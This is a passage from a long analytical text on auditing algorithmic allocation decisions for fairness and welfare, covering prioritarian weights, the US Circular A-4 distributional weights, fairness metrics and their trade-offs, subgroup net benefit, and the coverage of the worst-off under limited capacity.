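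Harsanyi replied in 1975 that maximin is a bad rule for choosing under uncertainty. Someone with a dull, poorly paid job in New York would have to turn down a good one in Chicago if taking it meant flying there, because the plane might crash. Maximin also ignores large gains to everyone but the worst off. If a plan gave each town resident 100 units instead of 10 and cut each remote resident from 4 to 3.9, both maximin and leximin would reject it. Rawls thought such cases would seldom arise under just institutions, where people's prospects tend to rise and fall together. He also meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, so it gives little support for judging a single clinic timetable by how the worst off fare under it.

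In a 1991 lecture, the philosopher Derek Parfit defended a view between these two, that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, regardless of what other people have. A prioritarian sum adds up g(u) for everyone, where u is a person's welfare and g rises more and more slowly as u increases. If g(u) is u^(1−ε)/(1−ε), this sum ranks plans exactly as Atkinson's measure does when that measure is applied to levels of welfare. At ε = 2, the 100-unit plan counts as an improvement, since the equivalent rises from 8.70 to 28.9. Prioritarians can also say that levelling down, which closes a gap by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone, is simply a loss, while people who value equality for its own sake have to call it an improvement in at least one respect.

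Matthew Adler, a legal scholar, developed this view into a method for policy analysis in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012). He starts from people's claims for or against a policy. A claim is stronger when more welfare is at stake and when the person is worse off. In the clinic example, each remote resident has more at stake and is worse off than any town resident, and so has a stronger claim. But there are nine times as many town residents, so priority for the worst-off doesn't settle the case until someone chooses g.

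Risk raises a harder problem for prioritarians. Suppose a patient can choose between a treatment that leaves her at 4 units of utility for certain and one with an even chance of leaving her at 1 or 8. The second has the higher expected utility, 4.5, so she prefers it. If g is the square root, the first treatment scores 2 and the second scores about 1.91 on average, so a prioritarian who compares average scores would overrule her although nobody else is affected. Prioritarians can answer that they care about how lives turn out, and that the second treatment could leave her at 1. Many people find that answer unconvincing when the risk is hers alone to take.

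### Distributional weights in benefit-cost analysis

A government can keep money as its unit and still correct for income by multiplying each group's gains and losses by a distributional weight. In the United States, OMB's *Circular A-94* (2023), guidance on federal spending from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), gave this formula:

weight = (the group's median income / national median income)^(−ε)

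Here ε is the rate at which an extra dollar loses value as income rises, and the circular set a default of 1.4. A dollar then counts as $2.64 for someone on half the median income and as 38 cents for someone on twice the median. Agencies could choose whether to use weights. They could also use one population-wide value for some benefits, such as a life saved, and OMB warned that weighting such a value by income might correct for income twice.

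The companion guidance on regulation, Circular A-4, used the same default. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, found that the final version of November 2023 kept the draft's default of 1.4, let agencies use another value if they justified it, and still required unweighted estimates. An agency could present the weighted result as its main estimate unless doing so was less informative about welfare.

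Economists estimate ε from how people buy insurance and save. *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (Acland, 2025) cites a range of 1.2 to 2.0 from recent work. These estimates describe how much less a dollar means to people as they get richer, so weights based on them are a utilitarian correction and give no extra priority to the worst-off. The whole range lies above the clinic example's crossing point of 1.16, which would count against the recommendation if clinic benefits lost value at the same rate as income, but nobody has shown that they do.

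Fixed weights can also hide a large loss. At ε = 1.4 and today's levels, a unit for a remote resident counts 3.61 times as much as a unit for a town resident. The 200 units lost then count as 721, less than the 900 gained, so the weighted total rises. Yet Atkinson's measure at the same ε falls from 8.97 to 8.71. The results differ because the fixed weight counts every lost unit as if the remote residents still had 4, while the second unit each of them loses hurts more than the first. Weights set at the starting level work for small changes, but if a group would lose a large share of what it has, an auditor should recompute welfare before and after the change.

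Other choices in the method affect the poorest people most. Weights become very large at very low incomes, so Acland caps them at 5, with a floor of 0.2 for high incomes, to avoid what critics call a "tyranny of the poor". He acknowledges that these thresholds are arbitrary. With ε at 1.6, the middle of his range, a person on a tenth of median income would have a weight of about 40. The cap cuts this to 5, the same as for someone on 37% of the median. Analysts also often group people into income bands and give everyone in a band the same weight. If a policy's costs fall on the poorest people in a band, that weight is too low for them. Ignoring household size can also distort weights, because the same income supports more people in a larger household. Acland calculates that people who identify as Hispanic live in households with 0.85 more members on average, so ignoring size understates their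 weights. Data on individual households can fix these last two problems.

The weights were controversial from the start. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) reports that most of the reviewers of the draft thought its main changes on distribution were unwise. Economists commonly object that taxes and cash benefits help poor people more cheaply than regulations or public projects do. That argument is good when the government will actually compensate the people who lose out, but weak when, for example, a remote resident loses a nurse and receives no payment.

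Agencies had little time to try the weights. In 2024, at the Food and Drug Administration, Acland worked on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register. In February 2025 an executive order (Federal Register, 2025) directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version of A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version, under which agencies describe distributional effects separately and have no system of weights. OMB did so in a memorandum of 12 February, and its list showed no later memorandum on A-4 as of 24 June 2026. In April 2025 *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) also restored the 1992 version of that circular.

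The same order requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal for each new one, and to keep the total added cost of the year's regulations well below zero. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that these requirements in effect replace a benefit-cost test with a comparison of costs and cost savings. It also describes an October 2025 memo that drops the requirement for regulatory analysis when an agency considers a rule unlawful on its face. In such cases, an agency can repeal a rule that protects poor people without making any estimate, weighted or unweighted, of what they would lose.

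### Working back from a decision to its weights

An auditor can also work backwards from a decision to the welfare weights that would make it the best one. Kasy and Abebe do this for a programme that either admits or rejects each person. If a place costs c and is expected to improve a person's outcome by Δ > 0, admitting a person with weight ω adds ωΔ − c to the planner's objective. The best rule therefore admits people whose weight is above c/Δ and rejects those whose weight is below it. If the rule gives some people a place by lottery, their weight must equal c/Δ.

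Suppose a place costs £1,000 and would bring Ana 10 units of benefit and Ben 2. If the programme admits Ana and rejects Ben, it values a unit of benefit at £100 or more for Ana and £500 or less for Ben. Those limits allow equal weights, or weights that favour either of them. If it admits Ben and rejects Ana, it values a unit at £500 or more for Ben and £100 or less for Ana, so a unit for Ben counts at least five times as much. We can therefore learn much more about whom the programme favours from decisions that go against the size of the benefit than from decisions that follow it. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) derives exact weights in a related model, where each person's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal gain.

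In the clinic example, a town day yields 4.5 times as much as a remote day. A planner who could have moved days either way and stopped at 20 remote days must therefore have given a remote unit 4.5 times the weight of a town unit. The model recommends the legal minimum of remote days, which is consistent with any weight up to 4.5, but its objective sets the weight at 1. If the health service adopts the model, it replaces an implied weight of 4.5 with an explicit weight of 1, perhaps without anyone having discussed the change.

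The same reasoning gives the inequality aversion that each plan implies. Today's plan would be the best one at an aversion of about 1.64, equal days per head at exactly 1, and the recommendation at any value up to 0.88. Between 0.88 and 1.16, the recommendation is better than today's plan but some other plan is better still, so comparing a recommendation only with today's plan can miss a fairer option that scores higher on the same measure.

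An auditor can also apply the method to the care-management algorithm, under which Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. If the programme's benefit were proportional to a patient's number of chronic conditions, the automatic threshold would imply that a unit of benefit to a Black patient counted about 79% as much as a unit to a White patient (3.8 conditions divided by 4.8). The proportionality is an assumption, but the calculation shows how a difference in need at the same score becomes a difference in weights.

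Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, applied the idea to PROGRESA, a large Mexican anti-poverty programme that ranked households for support. They first used experimental data to estimate how much the programme improved consumption, child health and school attendance for different kinds of household. They then looked for the weights that best reproduced the ranking, given those effects. Indigenous households were more likely to get the programme, but they benefited so much more from it that the ranking was consistent with giving them a weight 11.7% lower than other households.

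The other weights mostly favoured disadvantaged households. A household's weight rose by 5.7% for each extra member and was 32.8% lower if its head had a high-school education. It fell by 0.14% for each 1% rise in income. As an elasticity, this is a tenth of OMB's default, but the two are not strictly comparable because the PROGRESA estimate separates the effect of income from those of household size, education and indigenous status. Björkegren and colleagues also found that a planner who cared only about schooling would have favoured richer households, while one who cared only about health would have favoured indigenous ones.

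An implied weight may not reflect what officials wanted. They may have misjudged who would benefit, or valued an outcome the analyst left out, which the method gives zero weight. Björkegren and colleagues warn that if officials are biased by race and the analyst leaves race out of the model, the bias can appear as a preference about income. The weights also depend on how the analyst measures benefit. If the analyst assumes that an extra peso does everyone equal good when it does more for the poor, the estimated weight on poor households will include that extra benefit. The method also needs evidence on how the programme would affect people it rejects, which usually requires an experiment or pilot that included them.

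Kasy and Abebe interpret implied weights as measuring people's effective power over a decision. An auditor can use them more modestly, by showing the organisation the weights and asking whether it would defend them. Björkegren and colleagues made a similar check in 2021. They asked Mexican residents how they would allocate support between hypothetical households, and the answers were similar to the weights the programme's ranking implied.

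## Fairness metrics: what each one tests and what it misses

Fairness metrics compare a model's decisions about two named groups and usually leave out how much anyone in either group has, whereas a welfare measure depends on how much people have, whatever their group. Most fairness metrics apply to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and an auditor can compute them from records of the model's decisions and what happened afterwards.

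For each person, let Y = 1 if they have the property the model is meant to predict, such as repaying a loan, and Y = 0 if they don't. Let D = 1 if the model selects or flags them, and let S be their score, if the model produces one. P₁ and P₂ are proportions within group 1 and group 2.

| Metric | Requirement | Complaint it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | P₁(D=1) = P₂(D=1) | The model selects people in my group less often |
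| Equal opportunity | P₁(D=1 given Y=1) = P₂(D=1 given Y=1) | Qualified people in my group miss out more often |
| Equalised odds | Equal opportunity, and P₁(D=1 given Y=0) = P₂(D=1 given Y=0) | The model makes more mistakes of some kind about my group |
| Predictive parity | P₁(Y=1 given D=1) = P₂(Y=1 given D=1) | A flag on someone in my group is wrong more often |
| Calibration | P₁(Y=1 given S=s) = P₂(Y=1 given S=s) for every score s | The same score means a different risk in my group |

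Demographic parity is the only one of these metrics that ignores the actual outcome, Y. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, make two objections to it. First, a bank can satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same proportion of each. This can easily happen when the bank has little data on one group. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out a model that predicts every repayment correctly. The paper proposes equalised odds and the weaker equal opportunity instead, both of which a perfect model always satisfies.

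Predictive parity is measured across everyone above a threshold, while calibration is measured separately at each score. A calibrated score can therefore fail predictive parity, for example if most of the selected people in one group are just above the threshold and most of those in the other are far above it.

### Why the metrics conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared error rates for Black and White defendants in COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that high-risk defendants of both races reoffended at similar rates, a property called predictive parity. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed why the same score could produce both results.

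The proof needs four quantities for each group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group with Y = 1.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who have Y = 1.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of people with Y = 1 whom the model fails to flag.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people with Y = 0 whom the model flags.

In a group of N people, pN have Y = 1, and the model correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people with Y = 0 gives:

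FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless there are no false positives at all. Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People with Y = 1 | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
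| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| People with Y = 0 | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

To lower group 1's false positive rate to 5% while keeping its PPV at 0.8, the model would have to miss 400 of the 500 people with Y = 1 instead of 100.

In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, a score with equal positive predictive value and equal false negative rates for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was larger, partly because the score had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants.

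Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They use a strict form of calibration, in which a share s of the people with score s have Y = 1 in each group. They also require both groups to have the same average score, h, among people with Y = 1, and the same average score, l, among people with Y = 0. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so ph + (1 − p)l = p, or l = p/(1 − p) × (1 − h). If p differs between the groups, this can hold for both only when h = 1 and l = 0, which means the score predicts perfectly.

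The exceptions are therefore perfect prediction and equal base rates. When base rates are equal, a score can meet all the conditions but does not always do so. Giving everyone the same score is one way to meet them, but it is useless for choosing between people. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the data are close to one of the exceptions. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software.

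Which failure matters more depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Chouldechova considers a court that gives flagged defendants the longest permitted penalty and everyone else the shortest. If those penalties are 12 months and 2 months, people in group 1 who would not reoffend serve 1.5 months more on average than their counterparts in group 2, because they are flagged 15 percentage points more often (10 months × 0.15). If flagged people get help instead, a false positive may only waste a visit, and the people the model misses bear most of the harm.

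### The decision-maker's objective as the standard of merit

Every metric in the table except demographic parity relies on Y, and the organisation usually decides what Y is, such as productivity for an employer or cost for an insurer. Kasy and Abebe call this quantity "merit", and their Observation 1 shows how little such metrics can detect. Suppose an employer can predict exactly who will be productive and hires those people and no one else, because that maximises profit. Everyone it hires is productive, whatever their group, so its hiring satisfies predictive parity. It also satisfies equalised odds. Both remain true even if one group is less productive because of bad schools, and however many of that group's members end up without work.

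Passing the test can also leave poor people worse off. In one of Kasy and Abebe's examples, two groups are the same size and half of each is productive. People in the richer group already have one unit of income and people in the poorer group have none. A job adds one unit. Because of a subsidy, the employer hires everyone in the poorer group but only the productive people in the richer group. This fails predictive parity, since only half of the people hired from the poorer group are productive. If the government abolishes the subsidy, the employer hires only productive people from both groups and passes, but a quarter of the population now has no income.

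Kasy and Abebe found a similar tension when they used the COMPAS data to estimate jail time under three sets of scores. In one set, they lowered every Black defendant's score by one point and raised every White defendant's by the same amount.

| Scores | Flagged defendants who reoffended, Black / White | Average days in jail, Black / White |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 |
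| Actual | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 |

The gap in predictive parity shrinks from 12 points to 4 and then to zero, while the gap in jail time rises from about 12 days to 23 and stays there. Perfect prediction adds 13 days to the average jail time for all defendants. These estimates rely on the strong assumption that defendants with the same recorded characteristics received their scores as if at random.

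The care-management algorithm had a related fault, because its Y was cost instead of illness. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) reviewed 63 metrics in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* and favour ones that do not use Y when recorded outcomes may reflect unequal access to care. They suggest that such a metric might have caught this fault earlier. But demographic parity, which compares selection rates, would probably have misled the auditor. Black patients made up 12% of the patients in the study but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so they would have appeared to be at an advantage.

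### Different error rates under a single threshold

Error rates can differ between groups even when a rule treats everyone with the same risk in the same way. Suppose everyone's true risk is either 60% or 10%, and a model predicts these risks exactly, so its scores are calibrated. A single threshold for both groups flags everyone at 60% and no one at 10%. If half of group 1 and a fifth of group 2 are at the higher risk, the false positive rate is about 31% in group 1 and 10% in group 2. The false negative rate is about 14% in group 1 and 40% in group 2.

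Error rates can differ between groups even when a decision-maker applies the same standard to both. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it, so it changes with the group's distribution of risk. To find out whether a decision-maker uses a harsher standard for one group, an auditor has to compare people close to the threshold.

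Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, concludes that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves when base rates differ, but that miscalibration can be. If a score overstates the risk of Black defendants by two points, detaining everyone who scores 8 or more means detaining White defendants whose risk is at least 8 and Black defendants whose risk is at least 6.

Fairness constraints such as equal error rates can leave every group worse off, as diabetes screening shows. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, used US survey data on 18,000 people and assumed that screening is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5%. At that threshold, their model missed 1.7% of White people with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian people with it. Thresholds of 0.9% for White people and 2.5% for Asian people would bring both rates to 0.7%.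 But Asian people with a risk of 2% would then go without a test they could expect to benefit from, and White people with a risk of 1% would have one whose drawbacks would probably outweigh its benefits.

Calibration is a better check on this kind of rule. A version of the model that ignored race and ethnicity estimated the risk for a 30-year-old Asian person with a body mass index of 21.5 at about 1.15%, but the true rate among Asian people with that score was close to 2%. Under that model, nearly 14% of Asian people would have missed a worthwhile test, and about 9% of White people would have had an unnecessary one.

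A calibrated score can still discriminate. Suppose half the loan applicants in a district have a 5% risk of default and half have a 35% risk. If a bank ignores their incomes and credit histories and scores them all at 20%, the score is calibrated for every group with the same mix of applicants, yet the bank can use it to refuse the whole district. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood. They add that a designer can unintentionally cause the same harm by leaving out an important predictor.

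Calibration also depends on the accuracy of Y. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes, and the model understated the true risk for every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. They could detect this only because everyone in the survey had been given a blood test.

### What happens to people under equal rates

A model that refuses everyone satisfies equalised odds, as Hardt and colleagues note, and so does one that decides by lottery. The metrics compare two groups under the same rule, not each group with its own baseline. If the old rule satisfied equal opportunity, a new rule that halves the share of qualified people who get a place in each group satisfies it too.

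Selection rates also don't measure how much people benefit. If the help works less well in one group, as a clinic day does in the remote area, that group benefits less even when selection rates are equal.

A measure for medical models in Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2025), *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, deals with these problems more directly. It estimates how well off each group is after the model's decisions:

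sNB = 1 − π + (λ/N) × [TP − t/(1 − t) × FP]

- sNB is the group's subgroup net benefit.
- N is the number of people in the group, and π is the share of them who have the disease or will develop it.
- TP is the number of people the model correctly selects for treatment, and FP is the number it selects unnecessarily.
- t is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. At that risk the expected benefit equals the expected harm, so one unnecessary treatment does t/(1 − t) times as much harm as one useful treatment does good.
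- λ is the share of the disease's harm that treatment removes, from 0 for a useless treatment to 1 for a complete cure.

The usual formula for net benefit leaves out 1 − π, the share of people without the disease, because it is the same for every model. Treating nobody therefore scores zero in every group, even though people in a group with more disease are worse off. Putting the term back lets an auditor compare how well off the groups are, as well as how much each gains from a model.

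Suppose the flags in the two-group table lead to treatment, with t at 20% and λ at 0.5. Group 1 rises from 0.50 to about 0.69, and group 2 rises from 0.80 to about 0.88. The rule fails demographic parity and equalised odds, but it helps both groups and narrows the gap between them from 0.30 to 0.19.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues' 2024 preprint applies the measure to a model that refers people at risk of type 2 diabetes to a lifestyle programme. The data come from 477,558 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. With t at 15% and λ at 0.58, the results per 10,000 people were:

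| Ethnic group | Nobody treated | Model that includes ethnicity | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

The gap between White and Asian people narrowed by 48 points (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). If the model had left out ethnicity, Asian people would have lost 32 of their 55 points. Treating a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25 points, but only by making both groups worse off. An auditor who reported only the change in the gap would have counted this as progress.

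The preprint also tests a lung cancer model that selects people for scans. With scans limited to 3% of people, the researchers tried different thresholds for the most deprived fifth of the population and for everyone else. Among the best available combinations, the result varied by 0.8 per 10,000 for the whole population and by 4.2 for the most deprived fifth. A health service could therefore favour the most deprived people while reducing the overall result very little.

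Someone has to choose t and λ, and the result can change with their choice. Estimates for small groups are imprecise, and a group's average can rise while some of its members become worse off. These examples use a baseline in which nobody receives treatment, so an auditor of an existing service would also need to calculate the measure for current practice. Matos and colleagues reviewed 63 metrics, and this was the only one that measured clinical usefulness. They recommend it where there is a clear clinical purpose but want more testing. They advise against equalised odds because it combines two error rates in a way that is hard to interpret.

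### Asking people which trade-off they want

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, also judge a decision rule by its consequences, but they include a preference for equality between groups. Stakeholders first say how much they value each outcome and how much they dislike unequal spending. A computer then looks for the rule with the highest score that the budget allows:

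score = average value of outcomes − Σ w_g × |c_g − c|

Here c_g is average spending per person in group g, c is average spending per person overall, and w_g is the weight stakeholders put on closing that group's gap. Σ sums over all groups. If every w_g is zero, the rule just maximises the value of outcomes.

The paper's main example uses 22,283 cases from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. Missing a court date can lead to arrest, so the office might pay for rides. Rides cost $5 a mile in the model, and Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse. With a budget of about $80,000, a rule that produced the most extra court appearances would spend $7.40 per White client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

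Equal spending would not give the two groups equal help, because the same money buys fewer rides for people who live farther away. The penalty also applies when a group receives more than the average, even if that group is the worst-off. Stakeholders who care about either problem would need a different penalty.

In a similar simulation with 5,000 Black and 5,000 White residents, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that the most efficient plan produced 730 extra appearances and gave Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving them half the rides reduced the total to 710, a loss of less than 3%. When they asked 144 Americans to choose between plans, only 19% chose the most efficient one. The most common choice was an equal split, but opinions varied widely. The researchers treat such surveys as one input into a decision.

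### Is fairness a property of an algorithm?

Subgroup net benefit still relies on assumptions about what will happen after a model makes its predictions. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that fairness is a property of the whole decision-making system, including the institution, its staff and the people it judges. On this view, calling an algorithm fair on the basis of its statistics is a category error.

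When judges in Kentucky began using risk scores to set bail, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban ones. Within any one county, the two groups saw similar increases in release. Since the gap came from how judges responded to the scores rather than from the scores themselves, no metric computed from the scores alone could have predicted it.

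Comparing groups can also distract from whether a system should exist. Even if COMPAS had made errors equally often for Black and White defendants, courts would still have been using it to help decide whether to jail people for crimes those people had not committed. Narayanan makes a similar point about software that screens job applicants. Vendors commission bias audits, but a tool that scored people at random could pass one. He knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent test of whether its product predicts job performance. In one investigation, a video-interview tool gave the same applicant a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Employers also use such tools mostly to fill low-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres, so the burden falls on poorer people. A metric that covers only one system cannot detect this.

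These arguments are strong reasons not to treat a passed test as proof of fairness, but weaker reasons to drop the metrics, and Narayanan does not call for that. He regards them as diagnostics that can alert people to discrimination, and objects to using them as constraints that a model must satisfy. He also credits public pressure over bias with some real changes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a CV-screening tool that was biased against women.

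The metrics also take little computation. Most need only the decisions, the outcomes and each person's group, so an outsider can often check a system without seeing how it works. Because they use so little information, they cannot show why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues prove that two systems can produce identical figures for different reasons, even when we might judge those reasons very differently.

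A gap in error rates between groups is most informative when there is no good reason to expect one. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite a study in which speech-recognition systems made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White ones. Nobody would expect Black speakers to be inherently harder to transcribe, so the difference probably reflects a lack of training data from Black speakers. Unequal error rates are much less informative for diabetes, where risk differs between groups.

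A gap in selection rates can also be a sign that a score underestimates one group. Liu and colleagues show that selecting more people from a disadvantaged group helps in a wider range of cases when lenders systematically underestimate that group's creditworthiness. An auditor who finds a gap should therefore check for measurement error before concluding that the groups really differ in risk.

Matos and colleagues found that studies rarely report confidence intervals for fairness metrics, even though the groups are often small. If a model misses 4 of the 20 people who need help in one group and 2 of 20 in another, the false negative rates are 20% and 10%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Comparing groups by one characteristic at a time can also miss harm to people who share several characteristics, such as older women in rural areas.

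## Measuring how many of the worst-off a recommendation reaches

An auditor who compares groups has to know in advance which groups to compare. An auditor can instead look at the people who have the least and measure what share of them the recommendation selects for help. This share is the coverage of the worst-off. Calculating it requires a record of whom the programme selected and an estimate of how each person would fare without help, but no data on race, sex or any other protected characteristic. If Y = 1 for anyone among the worst-off, coverage is the same quantity that equal opportunity compares between groups, calculated for the whole population.

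Coverage counts the people reached and ignores how much each receives. In the clinic example, today's plan and the recommendation both reach all the remote residents, who are the worst-off tenth, so coverage stays at 100% while their benefit halves. In the variant with 50 housebound town residents, coverage of the worst-off 5% is zero under both plans. Coverage is therefore best suited to programmes that offer a fixed form of help to some people and not to others.

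### Target share, capacity and value

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, describe such a programme with three quantities:

- The target share, β, is the fraction of the population that counts as worst-off.
- The screening capacity, α, is the fraction of the population that the programme can examine more closely and support.
- The value, V, is the fraction of the worst-off whom the programme screens, which is their coverage.

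The programme predicts everyone's outcome and screens the fraction α with the lowest predictions. If outcomes and prediction errors follow normal distributions, and the errors are unrelated to the predictions, then:

V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains, and its square root is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Φ⁻¹(α) is the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction α of the population below it. Φ₂ is the probability that two standard normal variables with the given correlation both fall below their respective points. The numerator is therefore the fraction of the population who are both screened and worst-off.

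The paper's illustration sets R² at 0.25 and both α and β at 0.2. In a population of 1,000, the programme can screen 200 people and hopes to find the 200 who are worst-off. The formula gives these results:

| Programme | Capacity | R² | Coverage | Worst-off people reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random selection | 20% | 0 | 20.0% | 40 |
| Starting point | 20% | 0.25 | 43.6% | 87 |
| Better predictions | 20% | 0.45 | 54.4% | 109 |
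| More capacity | 40% | 0.25 | 69.0% | 138 |
| Perfect predictions | 20% | 1 | 100% | 200 |

The starting programme has enough places for all of the worst-off but misses more than half of them. Raising R² by 0.2 reaches 22 more people, and raising capacity by 0.2 reaches 51 more.

### More places or better predictions

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues define the prediction-access ratio as the gain in coverage from extra capacity divided by the gain from better predictions. In the illustration it is about 2.4. Choosing between the two also requires knowing their costs, because a 0.2 rise in capacity, which here means screening twice as many people, may not cost the same as a 0.2 rise in R². Expanding capacity is the better purchase if it costs less than 2.4 times as much as improving the model.

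The paper proves how the ratio behaves in three situations. In one, capacity α is very small and the model has some predictive power, and the ratio grows roughly in line with α^(−1/(1−R²)) as capacity shrinks. This is because nearly everyone at the very top of the risk ranking is among the worst-off, so each new place usually reaches another person in need, while a better model would have few mistakes to correct.

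Better predictions increase coverage most when the model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. With capacity and target share both at 0.2, raising R² from zero to 0.01 increases coverage from 20% to about 24%, because the correlation rises from zero to 0.1. Raising R² from 0.25 to 0.26 adds only about 0.6 percentage points. Small improvements near perfect prediction also have a large effect if capacity equals the target share.

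Many real programmes lie between these extremes. The ratio is at least 1 for small, equal increases in capacity and R² whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target share is between 3% and 50%, and capacity is no larger than the target share.

All of this assumes that screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. That is reasonable for a short interview with a caseworker, but less so for an intrusive investigation, or when selection itself gives someone the scarce help.

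### German jobseekers

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues checked whether the results hold for real data using German administrative records on 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 periods of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model on periods that began in 2010 and 2011 to predict how many days each would last, up to 24 months, and tested it on periods that began in 2015. The model's R² was 0.15, which is typical for predictions of this kind. In Germany, unemployment counts as long-term after a year, and about 15% of periods lasted that long.

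Screening 10% of jobseekers reached 28% of the long-term unemployed, and screening 25% reached 56%. To reach three-quarters of those at high risk, the employment office would have needed to screen roughly 40% of all jobseekers, about 25 percentage points above the target share. The researchers compared adding 0.1 to capacity with adding 0.1 to R², and the results matched the theory. With the trained model, extra capacity usually increased the share reached by more than better prediction did. If the office had been selecting people at random, better prediction would have increased it more once capacity reached about 10%.

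A four-level decision tree, which fits on one sheet of paper, had a slightly lower R² and reached 1% to 8% fewer of the worst-off. An office could make up that loss by screening a few more people, and caseworkers could follow the reasoning behind each decision.

The researchers simulated better predictions by shrinking every error in the same proportion. A real improvement could be much more uneven. Collecting data on rural jobseekers, for example, might raise overall R² only slightly but identify many people the old model missed.

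### Why a worst-off person was missed

Low coverage can result from limited capacity as well as from a poor model. When capacity (α) is smaller than the target share (β), even perfect predictions can reach only α/β of the worst-off. For the German office screening 10% of jobseekers, that ceiling is 67%. The model reached 28% and missed 72%. A perfect model would still miss 33%, so prediction errors account for the other 39 percentage points. Screening 25% of jobseekers would raise the ceiling to 100% and cut the share missed to 44%, all of it due to prediction errors.

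An auditor should therefore report the model's coverage alongside the ceiling, the coverage from random selection (which equals α) and the coverage from the organisation's previous rule. If the model beats the previous rule but remains far below an acceptable level, a larger budget may help more than another model would.

A small budget can also widen gaps between subgroups. Moon and Guha prove that when an agency serves categories of people in strict order of need, the relative gap between subgroups can become arbitrarily large as resources shrink, even if everyone within a category has the same chance of getting help. Suppose the highest-need category contains 10% of one group and 2% of another. Everyone in both groups gets help if there are enough places, but if there are places for only half of that category, 5% of the first group and 1% of the second get help.

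A programme can miss people because it has no data on them. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) examines this for cash transfers in Ethiopia. Such programmes often use a proxy means test, which predicts a household's poverty from easily observed features. They cannot target a household individually if nobody has recorded those features, so administrators must divide their money between transfers and data collection. An audit should count people the model never scored separately from people it scored as better off than they are, because better modelling cannot help the first group.

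An agency can also decide in advance how many eligible people it is willing to miss. In a simulation of aid to poor neighbourhoods, *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) combines poverty estimates from satellite images with a small survey. Its procedure excludes neighbourhoods that are very likely to be above the poverty threshold, while capping the share of eligible ones it wrongly excludes. It sends aid to those clearly below the threshold and pays for surveys of the uncertain ones, which leaves less money for recipients.

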